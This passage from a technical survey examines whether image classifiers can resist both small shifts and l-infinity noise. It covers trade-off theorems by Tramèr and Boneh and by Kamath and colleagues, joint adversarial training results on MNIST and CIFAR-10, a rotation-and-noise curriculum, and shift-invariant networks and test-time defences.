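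The proof assumes infinite width, two layers, no bias terms and a training set of two exactly opposite pictures, x and −x. The mean brightness of x must also be nonzero, because otherwise the network can't distinguish x from −x. Finite-width networks seem to behave similarly on the dots. Singla and colleagues trained such networks on them and searched for the smallest harmful change with DDN, a gradient-based attack. On average, the attack needed an l2 change of about 1 for the fully connected network and about 1/√d for the shift-invariant one.

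### An invariant rule with a wide margin

The loss of margin could come from invariance itself or from combining invariance with a linear boundary. Examining a nonlinear rule that is just as invariant can distinguish between the two explanations.

Suppose a classifier compares each picture with all 784 white dots and all 784 black dots, and answers with the colour of the closest one. This nearest-neighbour rule is invariant to cyclic shifts, since its list contains every possible position. The squared distance from a picture z to the white dot at pixel i is |z|² + 1 − 2zᵢ, and the squared distance to the black dot there is |z|² + 1 + 2zᵢ. The closest white dot is therefore at the brightest pixel and the closest black dot at the darkest. The rule answers "white" whenever

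brightest pixel + darkest pixel > 0.

The smallest attack that reaches this rule's boundary from a white dot dims the dot from 1 to 0.5 and darkens one other pixel from 0 to −0.5. Its l2 size is √(0.25 + 0.25), or 0.71, however many pixels the picture has. In the l-infinity norm, the attacker needs a change of 0.5, which is a quarter of the full brightness range and about eight times the usual limit of 8/255.

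| Classifier for the dots, 784 pixels | Labels shifted dots correctly | l2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, looks at one pixel | No | 1 |
| Nearest neighbour over all shifts | Yes | 0.71 |
| Linear, equal weights | Yes | 0.036 |

Invariance alone reduces robustness somewhat. When the dots can move, the closest black-dot image to a white-dot image has its dot at a different pixel, and the distance between the two images is √2 instead of 2. The boundary has to pass between them, so no classifier that labels all the shifted dots correctly can keep its boundary more than 0.71 from both colours. But the much larger loss, from 0.71 to 0.036, occurs only when the classifier is also linear.

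A small convolutional network could apply the nearest-neighbour rule. It needs two filters one pixel wide, one that passes on the brightness and one that reverses its sign, followed by ReLU. The network then takes each filter's largest response in the picture and subtracts one maximum from the other. A network that averages over all positions can do nearly as well if it has bias terms. With a bias of −0.5, its filters ignore weak responses, so an attacker needs an l2 change of at least 0.5 at any picture size. Shift-invariant networks can therefore represent much more robust solutions than the one Singla and colleagues describe, which is the solution a certain kind of training finds.

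### A strong feature that a shift can hide

Linearity plays no part in a theorem by Tramèr and Boneh, published in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. It applies to every possible classifier, but only on one artificial dataset. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a grid of features of two kinds:

- One strong feature, x₀, varies around y with a standard deviation of 1/α.
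- Each of d weak features, x₁ to x_d, varies around yη with a standard deviation of 1, where η = α/√d.

With α = 2 and d = 200, the sign of the strong feature gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 56% of the time, but the slight tendencies of the weak features add up, so the sign of their sum is also right 97.7% of the time.

The two kinds of perturbation affect different features. L-infinity noise of up to 2η can move the centre of every weak feature from yη to −yη, so that together they indicate the wrong label. At d = 200, 2η is 0.28, which seldom changes the sign of a strong feature with a typical value of 1 or −1, and 2η shrinks as d grows. A shift doesn't affect the weak features as a group, because they all have the same distribution, but it moves the strong feature to one of N positions. For shifts of up to 3 pixels horizontally and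 vertically, N = 7 × 7 = 49.

A classifier can be robust to either perturbation. It can rely on the strong feature, which resists the noise, or it can ignore all 49 positions and add up the remaining weak features, which a shift does not change. The table gives the accuracy of each rule for α = 2, d = 200 and N = 49.

| Rule | Unperturbed | Worst l-infinity noise | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
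| Sign of the strong feature | 97.7% | 92.4% | about 0% |
| Sum of the weak features outside the 49 positions | 95.9% | 4.1% | 95.9% |

The strong-feature rule fails under shifts because the attacker can almost always find a weak feature with the wrong sign and shift it into the position the rule uses.

The theorem states that no classifier can avoid this choice. For every classifier f,

½ · [error under noise + error under shifts] ≥ ½ − O(1/√N).

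The last term is at most a constant times 1/√N. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of ½ under both perturbations, so when N is large, no classifier does much better on average than this one.

To prove this, Tramèr and Boneh make examples from opposite classes look alike. In an example with label +1, all features tend to be positive. The noise reverses the weak features, leaving a positive strong feature and weak features that tend to be negative. In an example with label −1, all features tend to be negative. The shift attacker moves the strong feature into one of the N positions, where a value around −1 hardly stands out because about one weak feature in five is already below −1. The attacker chooses a move that puts a weak feature with a value near +1 in the strong feature's old place, so this example also seems to have a positive strong feature and negative weak ones.

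The two perturbed inputs have slightly different distributions, but the difference shrinks like 1/√N as the number of hiding places, N, grows. Their true labels are opposite, so a classifier that is usually right about one is usually wrong about the other, and its accuracies under the two perturbations add up to little more than 100%.

For N = 49, α = 2 and d of at least 200, Tramèr and Boneh estimate that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%. They used 100,000 random samples for this estimate because the theorem doesn't specify the constant. The two accuracies therefore add up to at most about 115%, so a classifier with 92% accuracy under noise can have at most about 23% under the worst shift.

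Horizontal shifts of up to 3 pixels give only 7 positions, and Tramèr and Boneh offer no estimate for that case. If the gap between 50% and the minimum average error were exactly proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of positions, the minimum would fall from 42.5% to about 30%. But a formula for large N is unreliable at N = 7, so the conflict under small horizontal shifts could be stronger or weaker than this figure suggests.

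The strong feature is also unusually hard to find in these data because it is a single number with no recognisable surroundings, placed among independent numbers that vary more than it does. The white dot was easy to find anywhere because its background was flat. Here, the largest of the 48 weak features around the strong one is typically about 2.2, so a rule that looks for the brightest and darkest values would usually pick the wrong feature. In a photograph, an eye or a wheel covers many related pixels, and a shift of 3 pixels moves them all together, so a classifier has a much better chance of finding it again. Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions like theirs are far simpler than real data and may not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

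### A trade-off theorem in which both accuracies can be high

Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off on data with one strong feature and many weak ones, but their shifts leave the strong feature in place. The strong feature x₀ equals the label y with probability p ≥ ½ and −y otherwise. Each weak feature xₜ has mean 2cₜy/√d and standard deviation 1, where c₁, …, c_d is a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s. A random shift moves the weak features cyclically by a multiple of m places, which misaligns them with the pattern. The l-infinity noise is limited to 4/√d, just enough to negate the mean of every weak feature.

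In the published version, Theorem 2 states that if a classifier's accuracy under the worst noise is at least 1 − η, then its accuracy under random shifts is at most

ηp / (1 − p).

This formula seems to imply a severe conflict. For example, with p = 0.6 and η = 0.1, a classifier that keeps 90% accuracy under noise could have at most 15% accuracy under shifts.

The preprint by Kamath and colleagues from June 2021 contains a different Theorem 2, with a lower and an upper bound on shift accuracy:

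(1 − m/d)(1 − η) ≤ shift accuracy ≤ 1 − (m/d) · (1 − ηp/(1 − p)).

Kamath and colleagues point out that both bounds approach 1 − m/d as p approaches ½ and η approaches 0. For m = d/2, this limit is 50%, which is no better than guessing. For the published paper, they moved this version, now Theorem 3, and the remark about the limit to the *Supplementary Material*. In both versions, they conclude that robustness to noise and robustness to shifts can't both be high.

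That conclusion requires a classifier with a small η, which often can't exist on these data. Suppose a classifier labels every example twice, first unperturbed and then after the noise has reversed the weak features. The weak features point to the right label the first time and the wrong one the second, so over both rounds they provide no useful information. Only x₀ is informative, and it is right with probability p in each round, so the classifier's two accuracies average at most p. Accuracy under the worst noise can't exceed either of them, so it is also at most p.

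It follows that η is at least 1 − p. When p is close to ½, η can't be much below ½, so the limit with p near ½ and η near 0 never occurs. The example with 90% accuracy under noise can't occur either, because no classifier can exceed 60% when p = 0.6. Since η ≥ 1 − p, the published bound ηp/(1 − p) is at least p. The theorem therefore never forces shift accuracy below p, the highest accuracy any classifier can reach under noise.

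A simple rule that predicts the sign of x₀ reaches this level on both tests. Noise smaller than 1 can't reverse that sign, and the shifts don't move x₀, so the rule's accuracy is p in every case. For p = 0.95, the table compares it with a rule that relies on the pattern of weak features. The shift in the last column misaligns half of the pattern's signs.

| Rule | Unperturbed | Worst l-infinity noise | Shifted |
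|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Match with the pattern | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50% |

So both accuracies can be high at once, and the rule that fails on one test also fails on the other. The results agree because a shift changes the centre of each weak feature by either 0 or 4/√d, which is within the limit on the noise. An attacker who can add only noise can produce examples with the same statistics as shifted ones, so a classifier that withstands the noise must be at least as accurate on every shift as it is under the noise.

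Kamath and colleagues use this fact to derive their lower bound, but leave out the term for the zero shift, which is one of the allowed shifts. Including it raises the lower bound from (1 − m/d)(1 − η) to 1 − η. In their limiting case with m = d/2, the lower bound on shift accuracy is then close to 100% and the upper bound is close to 50%, which confirms that no such classifier exists.

The published inequality is correct, but it expresses a conflict between noise robustness and accuracy of any kind. A classifier's accuracy on unshifted examples has the same upper bound, by an argument that Kamath and colleagues take from earlier work on accuracy and robustness. They try to rule out this reading by proving that shift robustness is a separate requirement in their model. For a suitable pattern and p close to ½, the most accurate classifier on unshifted examples is right at least 97% of the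 time, but its accuracy drops to at most 85% when a shift misaligns the pattern. This shows that accuracy on unshifted examples doesn't guarantee accuracy on shifted ones. However, this classifier relies almost entirely on the weak pattern, so it also fails under the noise.

The fixed strong feature suits rotations better than shifts. Kamath and colleagues describe x₀ as the centre pixel of a picture rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and that pixel does stay in place. They also propose the model for horizontal shifts, but a shift moves every pixel. Although they interpret m as the range of the transformation, it is the step between neighbouring positions, since the shifts go all the way around for every m. The model is therefore of little use for studying shifts limited to a few pixels.

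### Whether a shift disturbs the robust features

The conflict in Tramèr and Boneh's data disappears if the shift leaves their strong feature in place. The rule that uses that feature's sign would then keep 92.4% accuracy under noise and 97.7% under shifts. Their theorem differs so much from that of Kamath and colleagues, despite the similar data, because the shift hides the noise-resistant feature in Tramèr and Boneh's data but doesn't affect it in Kamath and colleagues' data.

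The dots are an intermediate case, in which a shift moves the robust feature but doesn't hide it. A linear classifier can't search for a moving dot, so it must rely on mean brightness, a very weak clue. The nearest-neighbour rule can search for it and loses only 29% of its distance to the boundary. A conflict therefore requires both that the shift moves the robust features and that the classifier can't find them in their new place, either because its design is too limited or because the background hides them.

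Photographs probably resemble the dots more than Tramèr and Boneh's data in this respect. Noise of 8/255 can't remove a high-contrast outline, and a shift of a few pixels moves the outline together with everything around it. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it is well suited to detecting the shifted outline. The conflict would be more serious for classes that differ mainly in where something is, or in faint detail that looks like the background once it has moved. This dependence on the data might be one reason l-infinity training reduced shift robustness so much more on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although none of the three theorems models either dataset.

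Researchers could check whether the conflict is unavoidable on a real dataset by measuring the distance between its classes. Let D be the smallest distance between any allowed shift of a picture in one class and any allowed shift of a picture in another. Changing a shifted picture by less than D/2 leaves it closer to where it started than to any shifted picture from another class, so a nearest-neighbour rule over all the shifted pictures still labels it correctly. This holds in both the l2 and l-infinity norms.

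For an l-infinity limit of 8/255, D would have to exceed 16/255, or about 6% of the brightness range. If it does, at least one classifier gets every picture in the collection right under every combination of allowed shift and noise. That classifier might still do badly on new pictures, because nearest-neighbour rules on raw pixels often generalise poorly. Ordinary training might never find a better one.

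## Can one classifier resist both?

A classifier can learn to resist both kinds of change, but in tests from 2019 it was usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than classifiers trained against one kind. It also made more errors when the attacker could apply both changes to the same picture. These tests combined shifts with rotations, so the loss of accuracy for small shifts alone is unknown.

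### Choosing one change or combining two

An attacker may have to choose between shifting a picture and adding noise to it, or may be free to do both. Against the choosing attacker, a picture counts as correct if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed shift and, separately, under all noise within the limit. Against the combining attacker, the classifier must also be correct on

Tₛx + δ

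for every allowed shift s and every noise pattern δ within the limit. Leaving out the noise or the shift is always an option, so the combining attacker is at least as strong.

Engstrom and colleagues combined PGD at various l-infinity limits with either a random shift and rotation or a grid search over shifts and rotations, and the accuracy losses roughly added up. This result doesn't show that applying both changes to each picture is more effective than choosing the more harmful one. If noise fools the classifier on 10% of the pictures and shifts fool it on a different 30%, choosing already lowers accuracy by 40 points, the sum of the two losses.

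Tramèr and Boneh compared the two attackers in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. The attacker who combines noise with a shift and rotation must split a budget between them. If a share β goes to the shift and rotation, the attacker can use only that share of the range allowed for each, and the noise limit falls to (1 − β)ε. An attacker who could apply both at full strength would be stronger.

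For a linear classifier, splitting the budget between two norms gains nothing. If the full budget in one norm can lower a picture's score by A and the full budget in the other by B, a split lowers it by at most

(1 − β)A + βB,

which never exceeds the larger of A and B.

An attacker can sometimes do more harm by splitting the budget between noise and a shift than by choosing one, because the harm from a shift doesn't grow in proportion to its size. Suppose a linear classifier scores a picture 8 points above the threshold. Full-strength noise lowers the score by 6. The worst shift of up to 3 pixels is a 1-pixel shift, which also lowers the score by 6. Neither change alone fools the classifier. But if the attacker uses a third of the budget on the 1-pixel shift and the rest on noise, the score drops by 6 + 4 = 10, which is enough. Tramèr and Boneh prove that on their artificial data, which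 has one strong feature and many weak ones, splitting causes strictly more errors than choosing. The proof covers linear classifiers that give every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest.

### Training on both kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh extended adversarial training to several attacks in two ways. Let x be a training picture with label y, and let A₁(x), …, Aₙ(x) be the versions of x that the n attacks produce.

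- The "max" strategy trains on the version with the highest loss, maxₖ L(Aₖ(x), y).
- The "avg" strategy trains on all the versions and minimises their average loss, (1/n) Σₖ L(Aₖ(x), y).

Training time grows in proportion to the number of attacks under either strategy, because "max" also has to run every attack to find the worst version.

The l-infinity limits were 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10, which is half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The spatial attack searched through shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The last column of the table gives accuracy against an attacker who can choose either attack.

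| Images | Trained against | Unperturbed | l-infinity noise | Shifts and rotations | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Noise | 99.1% | 91.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| MNIST | Shifts and rotations | 99.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | Both, "avg" | 99.2% | 88.2% | 86.4% | 82.9% |
| MNIST | Both, "max" | 98.9% | 89.6% | 85.6% | 83.8% |
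| CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 5.9% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 92.0% | 71.0% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shifts and rotations | 94.9% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, "avg" | 93.6% | 67.8% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both, "max" | 93.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% | 65.7% |

Joint training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 8.7% to 65.7% against an attacker who chooses between the two perturbations. If training against both had not reduced accuracy, the network could have reached 71.0%, the accuracy under noise of a network trained only on noise. The shortfall is 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on MNIST, which fits Tramèr and Boneh's summary that joint training usually adds 5 to 10 points of error.

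Joint training lowers accuracy mostly under shifts and rotations. With the "max" strategy, accuracy under noise is less than 2 points below the specialist's on both datasets, a difference that could be chance with 1,000 test pictures. Accuracy under shifts and rotations is below the specialist's by 9.0 points on MNIST and 7.3 on CIFAR-10. On unperturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, joint training gave slightly higher accuracy than noise training alone.

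The two weaknesses often affect the same pictures. The "max" network for CIFAR-10 withstands both attacks on 65.7% of pictures, only noise on 3.9%, only shifts and rotations on 9.5%, and neither on 20.9%. Tramèr and Boneh take this overlap as a hint that some pictures are easier to classify robustly whatever the perturbation.

Networks trained against several types of noise, without shifts or rotations, also fall short of the ideal. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against l-infinity noise and l1 noise, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, and it fell 5.1 points short. An MNIST network trained against l-infinity, l1 and l2 noise fell 19.4 points short. They attribute part of the MNIST shortfall to gradient masking, in which the network remains vulnerable but gives the attack no useful gradient to follow.

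*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) also found that some perturbations combine better than others. Training against l1 attacks tended to improve robustness to geometric changes, and training against attacks that add Gabor patterns (fine wavy stripes) improved robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Training against JPEG compression reduced overall robustness.

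### Is the cost avoidable?

Part of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from the training method. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a shifted or rotated picture has black pixels at its edge, which noise of 4/255 can't normally produce. A simple program could check for a black edge, send pictures that have one to the network trained only against shifts and rotations, and send the rest to the network trained only against noise. This combination would average about 76.8% accuracy over the two attacks, while the jointly trained networks reach 73.0% and 72.4%. Tramèr and Boneh leave open why joint training doesn't lead to this solution.

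The program would have little practical use, though. A crop shift leaves no black edge for it to detect. An attacker could also shift the picture slightly and then add noise, so that the program sends it to a specialist with 0.0% accuracy under noise.

Both jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they were large enough to fit both kinds of change, but they were less accurate on new pictures. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they failed to find features robust to both attacks. More training pictures might help, though these experiments didn't test that.

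The next table shows what happened when the attacker could split the budget against the "max" networks.

| Images | Perturbations | Attacker chooses | Attacker splits the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity noise, shifts and rotations | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity noise, shifts and rotations | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity and l1 noise | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Splitting the budget between changes that included shifts and rotations lowered the networks' accuracy by another 21 points on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. Splitting it between two kinds of noise lowered accuracy by only 3 points, as the linear calculation would suggest if the network is close to linear around each picture. Training on one change at a time therefore leaves networks vulnerable to an attacker who combines changes. Training on combined changes as well might help, but Tramèr and Boneh didn't try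 this.

### A curriculum of rotations and noise

Kamath and colleagues did train on combined changes. Their method, CuSP, is a form of curriculum learning, in which a network trains on easy examples before hard ones. It ties the difficulty to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters. The version with the best balance works as follows:

1. Rotate each training picture by a random angle of up to 120 degrees in either direction.
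2. Run PGD on the rotated picture with a limit of 2/255, and train the network on the result.
3. When the learning rate drops to a tenth of its value, at the 75th pass through the training set, raise the limits to 150 degrees and 4/255.
4. When it drops again, at the 90th pass, raise them to 180 degrees and 8/255.

The table shows the results for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. "Spatial accuracy" is accuracy on images randomly rotated by up to 180 degrees, without noise. "Adversarial accuracy" is accuracy on unrotated images under a PGD attack at 8/255.

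| Training | Unperturbed accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Spatial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | 80.1% | 44.9% | 33.1% |
| PGD first, then rotations | 85.5% | 0.0% | 84.0% |
| Rotations first, then PGD | 81.0% | 45.8% | 33.2% |
| PGD on rotated pictures, full strength throughout | 54.6% | 32.8% | 53.7% |
| Curriculum, 30, 60, 180 degrees | 65.9% | 38.6% | 53.3% |
| Curriculum, 60, 120, 180 degrees | 65.9% | 37.2% | 59.1% |
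| Curriculum, 120, 150, 180 degrees | 65.0% | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Only the noise grows, 180 degrees throughout | 62.2% | 33.6% | 61.1% |
| Only the rotations grow, 8/255 throughout | 58.1% | 35.6% | 55.5% |

Training in two separate stages fails because the second stage erases what the network learned in the first. A network trained with PGD and then on rotations has no adversarial accuracy left. One trained on rotations and then with PGD handles rotations no better than a network that never saw them. Kamath and colleagues describe this as a version of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one.

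The best-balanced curriculum beats training with noise and rotations at full strength throughout by 3.2 points on adversarial accuracy, 7.7 on spatial accuracy and 10.4 on accuracy for unperturbed pictures. Most of the spatial gain comes from increasing the noise gradually, and most of the adversarial gain comes from increasing the rotations gradually.

The curriculum still lowers unperturbed accuracy a lot, to 65.0% from 80.1% with PGD alone, and this drop explains almost all of the loss of adversarial accuracy. Under attack, the PGD network keeps 56.0% of its unperturbed accuracy and the curriculum network keeps 55.4%. The curriculum seems to make the network worse at recognising objects without making it more sensitive to noise, which is plausible when the network has to learn every object at every angle.

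We can learn little about small shifts from the table, because "spatial" here means rotations of up to 180 degrees. A network trained only with PGD does very poorly on upside-down pictures, but the l-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues lost only about 2 points under random shifts of up to 3 pixels. A curriculum would therefore have little room to improve robustness to small random shifts. It could help more against the worst-case shift, but Kamath and colleagues measured only random spatial changes. They also scored rotations and noise separately, so their table doesn't show how the networks would perform against an attacker who combines the two.

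### Adversarial training of a shift-invariant network

A network that is shift-invariant by design doesn't have to learn to resist shifts, so it could spend all its training on noise. Kamath and colleagues give a short argument that an exactly invariant classifier is no easier to fool on transformed pictures than on the originals. For whole-pixel cyclic shifts it runs as follows. Let δ′ be the noise pattern δ moved back by s places. Then

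f(Tₛx + δ) = f(Tₛ(x + δ′)) = f(x + δ′).

The first step holds because shifting a sum is the same as shifting its parts, and the second because f is invariant. A cyclic shift only rearranges the pixels, so δ′ is as large as δ in any of the norms used here. An attacker who combines a shift with noise can therefore achieve no more than one who uses noise alone. Worst-case accuracy against either the choosing or the combining attacker equals accuracy against noise.

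Training can't erase this invariance either, because the network's structure guarantees it whatever the weights are. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports that networks with adaptive polyphase sampling kept 100% consistency on unfamiliar pictures, both CIFAR-10 pictures with erased patches and pictures turned upside down. Networks that relied on augmentation or blurring became less consistent as the erased patches grew.

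The experiments by Singla and colleagues and by Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that the trade-off could reappear as lower accuracy against noise, but none of these experiments combined exact invariance with adversarial training. The argument also fails for crop shifts and shifts that leave a black edge, because both do more than rearrange the pixels.

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that trains an exactly shift-invariant network against norm-bounded attacks, or that repeats Tramèr and Boneh's joint training on current networks. The closest study is *Feature-level analysis and adversarial transfer in rotationally equivariant quantum machine learning* (2026), which applies l-infinity adversarial training to a rotation-equivariant model for quantum computers. This training made the model more robust but, as usual, less accurate on unperturbed inputs.

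Removing the average brightness around each ring of pixels from that model's features improved its robustness to attacks computed on each of the other models tested. In most cases, it also preserved ordinary accuracy better than adversarial training did. Ring averages don't change when an image rotates, much as mean brightness doesn't change when an image shifts. Singla and colleagues' invariant linear classifier had to rely on mean brightness, which was a fragile feature. Removing such a feature might therefore make an invariant network more robust, provided that it has better ones to use.

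### Shifting the picture before classifying it

Shifts can also serve as a defence after training. Engstrom and colleagues had a network classify several randomly shifted and rotated copies of each picture and return the most common label. The copies were shifted by at most 5% of the image size and rotated by at most 15 degrees, half the attacker's range. On CIFAR-10, voting raised the worst-case accuracy of a network trained with the worst-of-10 method from 71.2% to 81.5%. It raised the standard network's worst-case accuracy only from 2.8% to 7.9%, and lowered its accuracy on unperturbed pictures from 92.6% to 80.4%.

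*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) uses a similar idea against adversarial attacks. It shifts the image by whole pixels, realigns the resulting feature maps and combines them. Small rotations also made an undefended ResNet-50 more robust, but shifts worked better at the stronger settings. The paper's explanation is that convolutional filters are the same at every position but not at every angle, so feature maps can be realigned more closely after a shift than after a rotation.

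Both defences average over small movements of the image, so one procedure might reduce both weaknesses without retraining. To test this, researchers would have to attack the procedure with shifts and noise together, and let the attacker search for noise that still fools the classifier after the defence has moved the image.
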